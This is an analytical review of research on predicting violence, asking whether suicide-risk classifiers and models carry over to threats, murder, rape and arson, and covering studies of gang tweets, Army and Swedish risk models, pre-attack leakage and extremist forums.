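Some classifiers work about as well on a different kind of text. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) took programs that estimate people's traits from their Facebook posts and ran them on text messages. Except for age and gender, the estimates matched people's self-reports about as well as they had on Facebook. But the correlations for depression were below 0.4 even on Facebook, so there was little accuracy to lose, and a modest drop would have been hard to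 detect.

### Violence classifiers on new platforms

If threats look much the same on every platform, a company could use a classifier that somebody else had trained on threats instead of the suicide classifier. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*. They collected 30,000 posts. About a third came from a forum for incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate), a third from Parler (a right-wing site similar to Twitter), and a third from political forums on Reddit. Three people read each post, and the majority decided whether it was violent.

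They adapted their definition of violence from the World Health Organization's. A post is violent if it contains the use or threat of physical force and the threat is likely to cause harm, which may be psychological. "I am going to kill you" therefore counts even if the writer lives too far away to ever reach the target. A news report of a shooting doesn't count, and neither does an ordinary user's call for the United States to invade Canada, because the user has no control over the army. The definition includes force against oneself, so in principle some suicidal posts would count too.

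Only 243 of the 30,000 posts (0.81%) met the definition. The share was 1.56% on Parler, 0.73% on the incel forum and 0.12% on Reddit, which bans violent posts. Only 13 posts, nearly all from the incel forum, contained sexual violence, far too few to train a program to recognise rape threats.

The readers disagreed about 676 posts, nearly three times as many as were finally labelled violent. They disagreed over jokes, vague hints, and hypothetical statements such as "if this happens, people should do that". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier can't be much more reliable than this on borderline posts, because the labels it learns from are in dispute.

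Chen and colleagues then used an older collection of YouTube comments in which other researchers had labelled violent sentences. They trained a simple classifier, which looks only at which words appear, not their order, on one collection and tested it on the other. They did not train on Parler and test on Reddit, for example, so the study can't show how the three sites differ. For these tests they used equal numbers of violent and non-violent texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

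| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | YouTube | 82.2% | 0.90 |
| New collection | YouTube | 72.3% | 0.80 |
| New collection | New collection | 73.6% | 0.81 |
| YouTube | New collection | 68.0% | 0.74 |

Using a borrowed classifier lowered accuracy by about ten points on YouTube and about six on the new collection. This is a fairly good result for such a crude method. Chen and colleagues conclude that violent language is similar enough across platforms for a small site to start from someone else's data. The errors they describe are mostly those a word counter would make, such as missing euphemisms, references to guillotines, and threats buried in long, otherwise harmless posts.

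But the two collections had similar definitions of violence, so the test involved a large change in P(x) and only a small change in P(y given x). It therefore provides little evidence about how well a classifier trained to detect suicide posts would detect threats. Chen and colleagues also balanced the data, which removed any change in P(y). If 0.81% of posts were violent, and a classifier flagged 72% of those and correctly left 72% of the rest unflagged, only about 2% of the posts it flagged would be violent.

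The rarity of threats also makes light retraining harder than it was for Pall and Yadav. A random sample of 625 posts from the new collection would contain about five violent ones, and a sample of the same size from its Reddit forums would probably contain one or none. A company would have to search for examples, and a keyword search would find only the threats that use those keywords. Facebook's approach to suicide would probably work better, since people already report threatening posts, and the reports that moderators reject would supply examples of posts that aren't threats, such as jokes and song lyrics. The method used to build a suicide classifier may therefore work much better for threats than the classifier itself.

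### Gang tweets in Chicago

Researchers at Columbia University spent several years trying to find signs of coming violence in tweets by young people connected with Chicago gangs. The work began with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who posted more than 27,000 tweets before she was killed in April 2014. Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016), in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, noticed that threats in her circle often followed posts mourning a friend. They hoped software could find both kinds of post so outreach workers could step in before grief led to revenge.

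The researchers could not understand many of the tweets, so they hired young people from Chicago to explain them. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) give examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*. One tweet seemed to deny a killing, but it was a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. An emoji of clapping hands could mean shooting someone. In another tweet, the writer said he was smoking "Jay", which looks like a remark about marijuana, but Jay was a dead member of a rival gang whom the writer had allegedly killed. The writer was boasting about the killing and insulting Jay's friends.

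An outsider, and any program trained on the outsider's labels, would therefore flag the song and miss the boast.

For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had two social work students with weeks of training and two local people label the same 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggression, while the local people labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements between the two groups about aggression, the local people saw it and the students did not. Hand signs were a major reason. The local people knew, for instance, that making a gang's sign pointing upwards shows allegiance, while pointing it downwards is an insult.

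The local readers may still have been wrong about some tweets. Patton and colleagues suggest that these readers may have leaned towards seeing aggression because missing a real threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have leaned the other way to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The two local readers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Sometimes local knowledge made a picture look more innocent. According to *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), students took a raised middle finger as a sign of disrespect, but local readers thought it was neutral.

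The students and the local readers agreed much more about grief than about aggression. The correlation between their labels was 0.84 for loss but only 0.38 for aggression. If this holds more widely, strangers may recognise distress more easily than threats, which is a problem for the analogy with suicide prevention. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from four people and one social network.

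The software showed the same pattern. Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, trained a neural network on 4,936 labelled tweets, of which 329 were aggressive and 734 expressed loss. Their best version had an F1 score of 76% for loss and 42% for aggression. It found 46% of the aggressive tweets, and 38% of the tweets it flagged as aggressive had that label. The gap may be partly because it had fewer aggressive tweets to learn from. An older type of program, used for comparison, mistook an angry, obscene tweet about a friend's death for aggression. A suicide classifier used to detect threats might make the same error.

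Chang and colleagues also found that the classifier did better if, before training on the labelled tweets, it learned how words relate to each other from about a million unlabelled tweets by people in the same social network. Using tweets from the same part of Chicago instead, or a large collection of tweets in African American English, worked no better on average than starting from random numbers. Since text from the same part of the city did not help, text from a suicide forum probably would not have either. Today's language models learn from far more text and would depend less on first learning from local tweets.

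Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, later found that the classifier was sometimes right for bad reasons. They hid one word at a time to see which words affected the result most. In more than 10% of the tweets labelled aggressive, the classifier relied heavily on words such as "a" and "on". Adding "on" to 800 tweets, where it sounded natural, changed the label of about 5% of them from non-aggressive to aggressive. They largely fixed this by having local experts highlight the words that mattered and training a new classifier to focus on them.

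The experts also reviewed the 329 tweets labelled as aggressive. They disputed the label on 39 (12%), although the original annotators had agreed very closely. In 55 of the 329, they found no aggressive words in the tweet, and the label depended on context such as an earlier post, a picture or a quarrel between the writer and the person he was addressing. A classifier that reads one tweet at a time could get these right only by chance.

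### Large language models

Much of this research is old for the field, and current large language models make a lot of it unnecessary. A company can switch such a model from detecting suicidal messages to detecting threats without retraining it. It only has to write an instruction in plain English to flag messages that threaten to hurt somebody else and ignore lyrics, jokes and news reports.

This deals with concept shift because the instruction states the new question. It also reduces the problem of unfamiliar text, since the model was trained on slang, song lyrics and arguments from all over the internet. A good 2026 model would almost certainly recognise that "they will pay" can be a threat, and would probably recognise a line by a famous rapper. It would not depend on the word "on" as the 2018 classifier did, although only testing can show whether it has other quirks. So there is little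 reason to start from a suicide classifier.

A company would still have to test the model on the people and platforms it plans to scan. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models to classify suicidal posts, lists testing across populations, platforms and writing styles as future work. A similar test for threats would need labels from people who understand the posts, so the company would still have to hire someone like the local readers in Chicago, if only to grade the model's answers.

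The post alone also doesn't give the model enough information to identify Jay as a dead rival. The writer's earlier posts and the local news could supply it, and Chang and colleagues found that even a simple summary of a user's recent tweets improved their classifier. But this means collecting much more information about everyone the system scans. The company would also still have to decide whose judgement the model should follow when readers disagree, as the students and the local readers did, and that choice could easily make the number of flags several times larger or smaller.

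With good instructions and enough context, a language model may be able to recognise violent content about as well as a careful, well-informed person. The labels in these studies all classify posts by their content. Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of their 243 violent posts led to an attack. They didn't need to, because a death threat can terrify its target whether or not the writer means it, so content is the right standard for a moderator deciding whether to delete a post.

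Whether a post contains a threat is a poor standard for deciding whether to send the police. Suppose two men post "I am going to kill you". One is in another country, and the other is parked outside the victim's house with a gun. A perfect threat classifier would flag both posts. If everything the men have written online is the same, a better language model could not tell them apart either, because the difference is not in the text.

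## Rebuilding suicide models to predict murder, rape and arson

What two men have written isn't enough to tell which is in another country and which is parked outside the house. Suicide researchers use facts beyond people's writing. They follow a large group and have a program work out which facts best separate those who died by suicide from the rest. Even if a suicide classifier is no good at finding threats, this method might work for crime if researchers recorded murders, rapes or arsons instead of suicides.

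The closest tests of this idea, one in the US Army and one in Sweden, used official records, not online text. In each case, the same research group modelled both suicide and violence. The results show how well the method works when researchers know a great deal about everyone's past and can look up what people did next. A social media company usually has neither kind of information.

### Suicide and violent crime in the US Army

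The Army's suicide rate rose sharply from 2004. In response, a research programme called Army STARRS (the Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers) combined 38 military data systems covering soldiers' health, careers and criminal offences.

*Predicting Suicides After Psychiatric Hospitalization in US Army Soldiers* (Kessler, Warner and colleagues, 2015) used these records to study 40,820 soldiers admitted to hospital with a psychiatric diagnosis between 2004 and 2009. Some were admitted more than once, making 53,769 hospital stays in total. Sixty-eight of the soldiers killed themselves within a year of leaving hospital.

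The researchers turned the records into 421 variables, such as age at enlistment, antidepressant prescriptions and the number of pistols a soldier had registered. When they checked each variable separately, 131 seemed related to suicide at the usual 5% level of significance, compared with about 21 expected by chance alone. They then used the lasso, a type of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, and it kept 73 variables.

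The AUC was 0.85. The 5% of hospital stays with the highest scores came before 36 of the 68 suicides (53%). But that group included 2,689 stays, so the PPV was only 1.3%.

Even these results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. The model had more variables than suicides to learn from, and the researchers had used all 68 suicides to choose the variables. In a simplified version of the model, hearing loss was a stronger predictor than a previous suicide attempt, which is one sign of the problem. When Kessler, Stein and colleagues (2016) built a similar model for suicides after outpatient visits, it became less stable when they used data from 2008–2009 to predict suicides in 2010–2012.

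The group then applied much the same method to crime. *Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army* (Rosellini, Monahan and colleagues, 2015) covered all 975,057 soldiers who served between 2004 and 2009. Of these, 5,771 had a first recorded offence of murder or manslaughter, kidnapping, aggravated arson, aggravated assault or robbery against someone outside their family. The main predictors were low social and economic status, being early in a career, earlier crimes and treatment for a mental disorder. The model's AUC was 0.80 to 0.82, and still 0.77 when the researchers tested it on soldiers from 2011–2013.

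In *Predicting Sexual Assault Perpetration in the U.S. Army Using Administrative Data*, Rosellini, Monahan and colleagues built four models, one each for adult and child victims inside and outside the soldier's family.

| Outcome | Soldiers studied | Cases | Share of cases in the top 5% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after a psychiatric hospital stay | 40,820 | 68 | 53% |
| Major violent crime outside the family | 975,057 | 5,771 | 33–36% |
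| Sexual assault outside the family | 821,807 men | 6,024 | 16–20% |
| Sexual assault within the family | 821,807 men | 715 | 34–65% |

All of these models did much better than chance, which would put 5% of the cases in the top 5%. The weakest result was for sexual assault outside the family, which was far more common than sexual assault within it. The suicide model is not directly comparable with the others because it covered only soldiers who had been in hospital.

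Bernecker, Rosellini and colleagues (2018), in *Improving risk prediction accuracy for new soldiers in the U.S. Army*, applied the models to 18,838 men who had just joined the Army and followed them for two to four years. Among the 5% of men with the highest scores for major violence, they estimated that 6.8% would be accused of it within three years. The equivalent figure for sexual violence was 2.8%. Both are higher than the 1.3% for suicide, mainly because the crimes are more common.

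The new soldiers had also answered a long questionnaire about their childhoods, personalities, mental health and past violence. Adding the answers raised the two figures to 7.9% and 3.5%. Bernecker and colleagues concluded that even very detailed official records could not replace asking people about themselves. They thought the combined scores might be good enough to decide who should be offered a cheap and harmless programme, but perhaps not for anything that would hurt a soldier's career if the score was wrong.

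The questionnaire also made it possible to test whether knowing someone's suicide risk helps to predict violence. *Using self-report surveys at the beginning of service* (Rosellini, Stein and colleagues, 2017) used the answers to build models for 12 outcomes. The AUC was 0.78 for both major violence and sexual assault, and 0.74 for suicide attempts. Soldiers with a high score for one outcome tended to have high scores for others, but adding those other scores to a model did not improve its predictions, partly because all the scores came from the same answers. Still, the result suggests that someone who wants to predict violence should build a violence model from the start, and would gain little from already having a suicide model.

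### The same patients in Sweden

A group led by Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, made an even closer comparison by building one model for violence and another for suicide using data on the same 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness. Sweden gives every resident an identification number, so the researchers could link each patient's medical records to registers of convictions, deaths, income and family members. They built both models on 58,771 patients and tested them on the other 16,387, who lived in different parts of the country.

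*Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) describes the violence model, OxMIV (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool), which uses 16 facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a violent offence within a year. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes OxMIS, which uses 17 facts to estimate the chance of suicide over the same period. Many of the facts are the same, but their weights are very different. The table gives odds ratios, which show how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome when the others stay the same. A value of 1 means no difference.

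| Fact about the patient | Violent offence | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conviction for violence | 5.03 | 0.78 |
| Earlier self-harm | 1.23 | 2.55 |
| Male | 2.32 | 1.92 |
| Ten years older | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| In hospital at the time | 1.37 | 2.95 |
| Recently took antidepressants | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Received welfare or disability benefits | 1.42 | 0.83 |

The suicide figures for earlier violence and for benefits could be due to chance. The figures for antidepressants don't show that the drugs cause suicide, since doctors prescribe them to people who are already depressed.

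Suppose two men are alike except that the first has a conviction for violence and has never harmed himself, while the second has harmed himself and has no convictions. According to OxMIV, the first man's odds of a violent offence are about four times the second man's. According to OxMIS, the second man's odds of suicide are about three times the first man's. A hospital that used the suicide score to look for violent patients would rank these two men in the wrong order.

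The weights also depend on the population. In the US Army study, soldiers with recent offences for verbal assault or illegal weapons were more likely to kill themselves, whereas in Sweden a violent past had no clear connection with suicide. Even for suicide alone, one set of weights may not suit everyone. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2026) replaced OxMIS with two models, one for schizophrenia and related illnesses and one for bipolar disorder. A psychiatric admission in the past year multiplied the odds of suicide by 3.0 in bipolar disorder but only by 1.5 in schizophrenia. On Finnish patients the AUC was 0.77 for the bipolar model and 0.68 for the schizophrenia model, which also overestimated the risk until the researchers adjusted it. *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour* (Lamsma,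 Yu and colleagues, 2022) similarly adjusted OxMIV's probabilities for another group of patients, and *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) set out to update OxMIV for two British clinics.

In the Swedish test group, violence was easier to predict than suicide, with an AUC of 0.89 for OxMIV and 0.71 for OxMIS. At a 5% risk threshold, OxMIV flagged 62% of the patients who went on to offend, and 11% of those it flagged did so. At a 1% threshold, OxMIS flagged 55% of those who died by suicide, and 2% of those it flagged did so. Fazel and colleagues thought this too weak to label anyone "high risk", so the online version of OxMIS gives only a probability.

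Much of the difference probably comes from earlier convictions, which are a very strong predictor of later ones. This may be partly because the same people keep committing violence and partly because the police are quicker to suspect people they already know. The suicide model couldn't use earlier instances of its outcome as a predictor. But it had a better measure of that outcome, because Sweden's death register covers more than 99% of residents' deaths, while no register covers all assaults.

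Fazel and colleagues recommend OxMIV mainly for identifying patients who are unlikely to be violent. More than 99% of those it did not flag committed no recorded violent offence in the following year, but the same was true of nearly 99% of all the patients. A patient without a flag had a risk of about 0.5%, compared with 1.3% for the whole group. This difference may help a clinic decide who does not need a longer assessment, but it would be a weak basis for telling a worried relative that there is no danger.

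### Interviews in schools

A pilot study in Cincinnati by Drew Barzman, John Pestian and colleagues used people's own words instead of records. It analysed the language of interviews to assess the risk of school violence, using a clinician's rating of that risk as the outcome. The program therefore learned to reproduce the clinician's ratings, including any mistakes.

Such a program could still be useful to a school that can't get a psychiatrist to assess every worrying student, since it would give roughly the same answer as a psychiatrist. But to find out whether that answer is right, researchers would have to follow the students and see who became violent. They could do this for fights, which are common in schools, but would need an enormous number of students to do it for shootings.

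Similar work on suicide has the same limitation. *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* tested programs on 267 interviews between therapists and 60 students in eight schools. The programs, trained on recordings from two earlier studies, had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. This is a good result for speech from new schools, but the programs identified students who showed signs of risk at the time, not students who later attempted suicide.

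An interviewer can ask a boy directly whether he has thought about hurting anyone, and ask again if the answer is vague, but software that scans posts can only use what he chose to write.

### Murder, rape and arson

The Army and Swedish studies each group several crimes together. The Army's "major physical violence" ranges from robbery to murder. OxMIV's "violent offence" includes homicide and arson, but also indecent exposure, harassment and illegal threats, so a man convicted only of threatening his neighbour counts as violent in the Swedish data.

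Researchers group murder with other violent crimes to get enough cases. In the study of new soldiers, men were accused of major violence at a rate of 4.5 per 1,000 a year, about 24 times the suicide rate for the whole Army in the earlier study. Murder alone would have been far rarer. But a good result for the whole category is weak evidence that a model can predict the rarest crimes in it. If 100 of the Army's 5,771 violent offenders were killers, the model could have given all of them low scores with little effect on its overall accuracy.

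Murder is the rarest of the three crimes, and even in the United States it is less than half as common as suicide. Some murderers plan for months, but others kill someone in an unexpected fight, so their messages from the week before could not have contained a plan. When there is a plan, the best evidence of it is often something the person has done. *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online* describes a checklist for assessing teenagers who have made such threats. The checklist includes whether the teenager has bought a gun, practised shooting or drawn a map of the school. Assessors can check medical files and question both the teenager and people close to him.

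Almost every known murder leads to a death record, but that record names the victim. To train a model, researchers need to know who the killer was, and American police make no arrest in a large share of cases. Neither the Army group nor the Oxford group tested a model on murder alone. The best-known attempt, in Philadelphia, covered people on probation and parole, who already had criminal records.

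Rape is much more common than murder, but it has the worst records because most victims never go to the police. Unreported rapists appear in the data as men who did nothing, so the model trains on them as examples of harmless people.

A rapist may not have written anything that looks like a threat. Many rapists know their victims, and some don't regard what they did as rape. A man who intends to get a woman drunk and take her home might tell his friends that he has a date. Chen and colleagues found hardly any sexual violence in the posts they labelled. But an adult who sexually abuses a child may first spend weeks writing to the child to win the child's trust. Software can look for flattery, secrecy and requests for photographs in those messages, but a classifier for violent language would miss them.

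Of these studies, the Army's sexual assault models come closest to a test on rape, although sexual assault is a wider category. *Pre-service factors associated with sexual misconduct among male U.S. Marines* looks for links between men's answers to a survey before they joined and later convictions for an even wider range of sexual offences, from rape to indecent exposure. A model trained on that outcome might predict indecent exposure well and rape badly, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

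Police record more arsons than murders, but investigators first have to establish that a fire was set deliberately, and they usually fail to find out who set it. Arson is hard for a model to predict mainly because arsonists have so little in common. A shopkeeper who burns down his shop for the insurance money may have debts, no criminal record and every reason to keep quiet. A man who sets fire to his former girlfriend's car may have sent her threats all week, and a bored 14-year-old who lights a bin may have given no sign. A model might find the former boyfriend, mostly because of his threats.

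Both research groups included arson in their wider categories, but neither reported how well its model predicted arson specifically. Most research on predicting arson has studied people who have already set fires. It makes sense to start with a high-risk group. The Army's suicide researchers chose soldiers leaving psychiatric care because their suicide rate was about 14 times the Army's overall rate. The equivalent group for violent crime is people who have already committed it, and most tools for predicting crime were made for use with them.

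### Hiding, victims and opportunity

Violence is often expected to be harder to predict than suicide, at least from what people write, partly because a suicidal person may want somebody to notice, while an offender has reason to hide.

This is often true, but there are many exceptions on both sides. Plenty of suicidal people hide their plans because they don't want anyone to stop them or are afraid of being sent to hospital. And some violent people want an audience. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 announced his attack online and broadcast it on Facebook. The gang members in Chicago wrote for their rivals to read. A man who threatens his former wife wants her to see the message because he is trying to frighten her.

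How well software can predict a crime from someone's posts depends on what the person hopes to achieve. It might find someone who wants fame, revenge or obedience, but it is very unlikely to find someone who wants an inheritance. Private searches and chatbot conversations might reveal more, because people don't expect anyone else to read them. But once it is widely known that a chatbot company reports users to the police, a careful murderer will stop asking it questions, while people who are only venting or writing crime novels will have less reason to stop. The alerts could then become less accurate even if the software stayed the same.

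Questionnaires have this problem, but official records don't, because a man can't remove his own convictions from them. The new soldiers admitted to past violence in a voluntary study, after researchers told them their answers were confidential. If the Army started using the answers to decide whom to watch, men with a violent past would probably lie, and the improvement that Bernecker and colleagues found might disappear.

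The other reason is that violence requires a victim and an opportunity. A man angry enough to kill his brother may never do it if his brother has moved to Australia. In the Army study, new soldiers committed less violence in their first months, and Bernecker and colleagues suggest this was because instructors were watching them closely. If so, the risk could rise when training ended even if the soldiers themselves hadn't changed.

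Suicide also depends on opportunity, though. Soldiers with more registered pistols were more likely to kill themselves, and hospitals remove cords and blades from suicidal patients' rooms to limit opportunity. In some violent homes, the opportunity is always there because the victim lives with the offender. This may be one reason the Army's models predicted sexual assault better within the family than outside it. A simpler explanation is that a soldier who lives alone can't assault a child at home, so a model with data on who has a family can rule out many men immediately.

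Neither objection applies very well to some people, such as a man who intends to kill his wife and children and then himself. He is suicidal, his victims are in the house, and an alert about his suicidal messages might save him and his family if whoever responds asks about them.

Violence can be easier to detect than suicide because it involves a victim. A woman whose former husband is threatening her has his messages, and she may know whether he owns a gun and whether he has hurt her before. She can also report him herself, as worried friends report suicidal posts to Facebook.

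## Whether people who write about violence commit it

Threat assessors call it a direct threat when a man tells his former wife that he is going to kill her, and leakage when he tells his brother or writes it on a forum she never reads. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines leakage as telling a third party about an intent to harm a target. It can be a remark, a diary entry, a text message or a video, whether deliberate or careless, and it can be as vague as "I'm going hunting".

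People who plan attacks on public figures seldom warn the target. Meloy and O'Toole cite two studies covering 58 such attackers and assassins, none of whom had threatened the target or the police directly beforehand. But some attackers tell other people. Weeks before he assassinated Robert Kennedy in 1968, Sirhan Sirhan told a garbage collector that he would do it. George Sodini, who killed three women at a Pennsylvania gym in 2009, had blogged for months about his plan and about an earlier attempt, when he brought loaded guns but lost his nerve.

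Leakage is probably a less reliable warning sign than these cases suggest. In 1966 Charles Whitman told a psychiatrist at the University of Texas that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Five months later he did it, killing 14. The psychiatrist, who had not reported the remark, explained that other students often said similar things. Those students presumably never acted on them.

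### How many attackers leak

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each of which killed at least four people. Of the shooters, 79 (46.5%) had communicated an intent to do harm beforehand.

The study records one method for each shooter. Of the 79 who leaked, 52 did so in person and 10 online. Fifteen told a co-worker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, eight a friend or neighbour, seven a classmate, five a bartender or waitress, and two the police.

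By this count, software that read every post on the internet would have found leakage from about 6% of the shooters. The share would probably be higher today, because 69 of the 170 attacked before 1999, when few people posted online. But even if all ten online leakers were among the 101 later shooters, they would make up only 10% of that group. Some of those who leaked in person may also have posted, and the data end before people could confide in chatbots.

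To find out who had leaked, researchers searched public sources such as diaries, manifestos, social media posts, news reports and court records. At least three people coded each case. They could find only what somebody had recorded, so a shooter whose friends never spoke to a reporter would count as someone who didn't leak. Leakage can also be overcounted, because a man who has just learned that his colleague is a murderer may remember an ordinary angry remark as a warning. Only 35 of the 79 had specifically threatened a shooting, and the other 44 had threatened violence more generally.

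Other studies give different figures, partly because they define leakage differently. The FBI found it in 56% of 63 active shooters, according to ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter*. The US Secret Service found that at least one other person had known about the attacker's idea or plan in 81% of 37 school shootings. An earlier FBI study of school shooters counted stories, drawings and doodles, and found leakage in every case. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of killings by partners, separates "leakage" from a broader category, "leaking", which includes an interest in earlier attacks. A broad definition will cover more attackers, but also many more people who are only interested in crime.

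The timing of posts also matters. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, had posted on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* counts as leakage only his last post, which he wrote about a minute before he started shooting. He posted less in the week before the attack than he had earlier, and nothing on the day before it.

Researchers disagree about why people leak. Peterson and colleagues think it is often a cry for help, because 35 of the 53 shooters who had been suicidal before the attack leaked, compared with 15 of the 47 who showed no sign of suicidality. Meloy and O'Toole doubt that attackers generally want anyone to stop them, and suggest that they leak out of excitement, anxiety or a wish to frighten people. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors* (2025) mentions the simpler possibility that someone preoccupied with an attack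 finds it hard to keep quiet.

If the cry-for-help theory is right, an ordinary suicide alert might reach some future shooters. But the evidence for the theory is weakened because the researchers treated missing information about a shooter's mental health as a "no". Shooters whom reporters had investigated thoroughly were therefore more likely to be recorded both as suicidal and as having leaked their plans.

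### How many leakers attack

Peterson and colleagues' study shows how many attackers had leaked their intent, but anyone who receives an alert needs to know how many people who leak their intent will attack.

| | Attacked | Did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 79 | Unknown |
| Did not leak | 91 | Unknown |

Of the 170 attackers, 79 leaked. Calculating the share of leakers who attacked would mean dividing 79 by the total number of people who leaked, including those who never attacked anyone. A study of attackers can't provide that total, however many attackers it includes.

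About half of the shooters had leaked their intentions, but a rough calculation shows how small the share of leakers who become shooters could be. From 1999 to 2019, 49 of the shooters had leaked, or about 2.3 a year. If just one in 1,000 of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States told somebody each year that they intended to hurt people, there would be 250,000 leakers a year, of whom about one in 107,000 would carry out a mass shooting. Even if every shooter had leaked, the figure would be only one in 52,000.

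The assumption of one in 1,000 may well be too low. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) put questions from a study of terrorists to ordinary people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and western Europe. In an anonymous online survey of 706 people, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. A desire is not the same as an intent, and people who answer paid surveys may not be typical. But if even a small fraction of that 12.8% had said something that sounded like a plan, there would be far more than one leaker per 1,000 adults.

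The survey also suggests that scanning people's searches and reading habits for terrorist propaganda may do little to identify lone terrorists. About 12% of the people surveyed had engaged with propaganda by lone terrorists, such as a manifesto. Clemmow and colleagues found no reliable difference between this share and the share among 125 lone terrorists. The terrorists' figure comes from news reports and court documents, which probably miss some of what they read. Still, people look up manifestos for many reasons, probably most often because an attack has been in the news.

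Mass shootings are an extreme case because they are so rare. More people who tell others they intend violence will go on to hit someone or kill a partner than to commit a massacre. Meloy and O'Toole say that direct threats predict violence better the more intimate the relationship between the person making the threat and the target, so a former husband's threat deserves more concern than the same words from a stranger on a forum.

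To measure the share of leakers who attack, researchers would have to follow a group of leakers over time, as the suicide researchers followed their patients. Comparing attackers with people who had not attacked would be easier, and would show how much more common leakage is among attackers. Researchers would also need the base rate of attacks to convert that result, using Bayes' theorem, into the probability that a leaker will attack. In 2011, Meloy and O'Toole called for comparisons with people who leaked and never attacked, and with people who attacked without leaking.

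### Violent talk on an incel forum

On some forums, violent talk is so common that an investigator can learn very little from it about any one member. In *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, Matter, Grinberg and colleagues (2024) collected 6.9 million posts by 11,774 users of incels.is, the largest forum for incels. Two people labelled about 3,000 posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model labelled another 30,000. About 15% of the posts were violent, 9% explicitly and 6% implicitly.

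If that share holds for the whole forum, its users wrote roughly a million violent posts in about five years. The researchers cite a count of more than 50 deaths linked to incel attacks since 2014. Even if members of this forum had caused all those deaths, there would have been about 20,000 violent posts for each death.

The 15% figure depends heavily on the definition of violence, which included insults and remarks writers made about themselves, such as "I'm so ugly I should be killed." Chen and colleagues used a narrower definition and found that 0.73% of posts on an incel forum were violent.

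GPT-4's labels also depended on how many posts the researchers gave it at once. It classed 42% of the hand-labelled posts as violent when given ten at a time, but only 18% when given 200 at a time. The researchers settled on batches of 50, which came closest to the human labels. A 2026 model would probably be more consistent.

Users' posts became somewhat more violent over the years they spent on the forum, mostly after the first year. Matter and colleagues thought the change too slight to show radicalisation, and they did not check whether any of the users had hurt anyone. If a large share of long-standing members write more violently as they pick up the forum's habits, an investigator could mistake this common change for a sign that a member is moving towards an attack.

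### Extremists who act and extremists who post

A few researchers have compared the posts of extremists who committed violence with the posts of those who did not. *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) reviews this work, including several studies of 99 users of Stormfront, a large white supremacist forum. Some of the 99 had been violent offline.

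The non-violent users looked more dangerous than the violent ones because they posted more often, stayed active for longer, and wrote more posts about their ideology and more calls for violence. An earlier paper from the project, summarised in GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism Among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), found that posts attacking the movement's enemies were common among both groups and on the forum generally.

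Scrivens and Chermak suggest that the non-violent users saw themselves as the movement's ideologues, while the violent ones kept quiet to avoid the police. Former violent extremists have told interviewers that they changed their online behaviour for this reason. The violent users may also have been busy elsewhere.

One group of violent users posted little overall but posted more just before they left the forum, especially calls for others to commit violence. Violent users also devoted a larger share of their posts to such calls on the forum's busiest days. A sudden change in someone's posting may therefore be more informative than how much they post overall. However, the researchers found these patterns by searching through a small sample, and nobody seems to have tested them on new users.

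Scrivens and Chermak advise analysts to worry less about people who post constantly and more about those who post rarely, who "may in fact be the violent users". This risks the same mistake as treating most leakers as attackers, because the finding that violent users tended to post little doesn't show that people who post little tend to be violent. On incels.is, nearly a quarter of users had posted only once, so an analyst who followed the advice there would have to investigate thousands of people with very few posts from each.

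The Stormfront studies also can't show what people write before an attack, because the researchers don't know when the violent users committed violence. Some posts may date from afterwards. Scrivens and Chermak call for studies that establish these dates and compare posts from before and after the violence. They also note that younger extremists have moved to newer platforms and encrypted channels, where they may behave differently.

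Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, used posts from before the offence. They compared 26 right-wing extremists who later committed offences and were convicted of them with 48 who held similar views but had no such conviction. The cleaned dataset contained 119,473 posts from Gab, Discord and Iron March.

One of the researchers first read the posts of ten people from each group, without knowing which group they belonged to.

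| Content | Later convicted | Not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to commit violence | 0.30% of posts | 0.11% |
| Mention of weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Call for others to commit violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |

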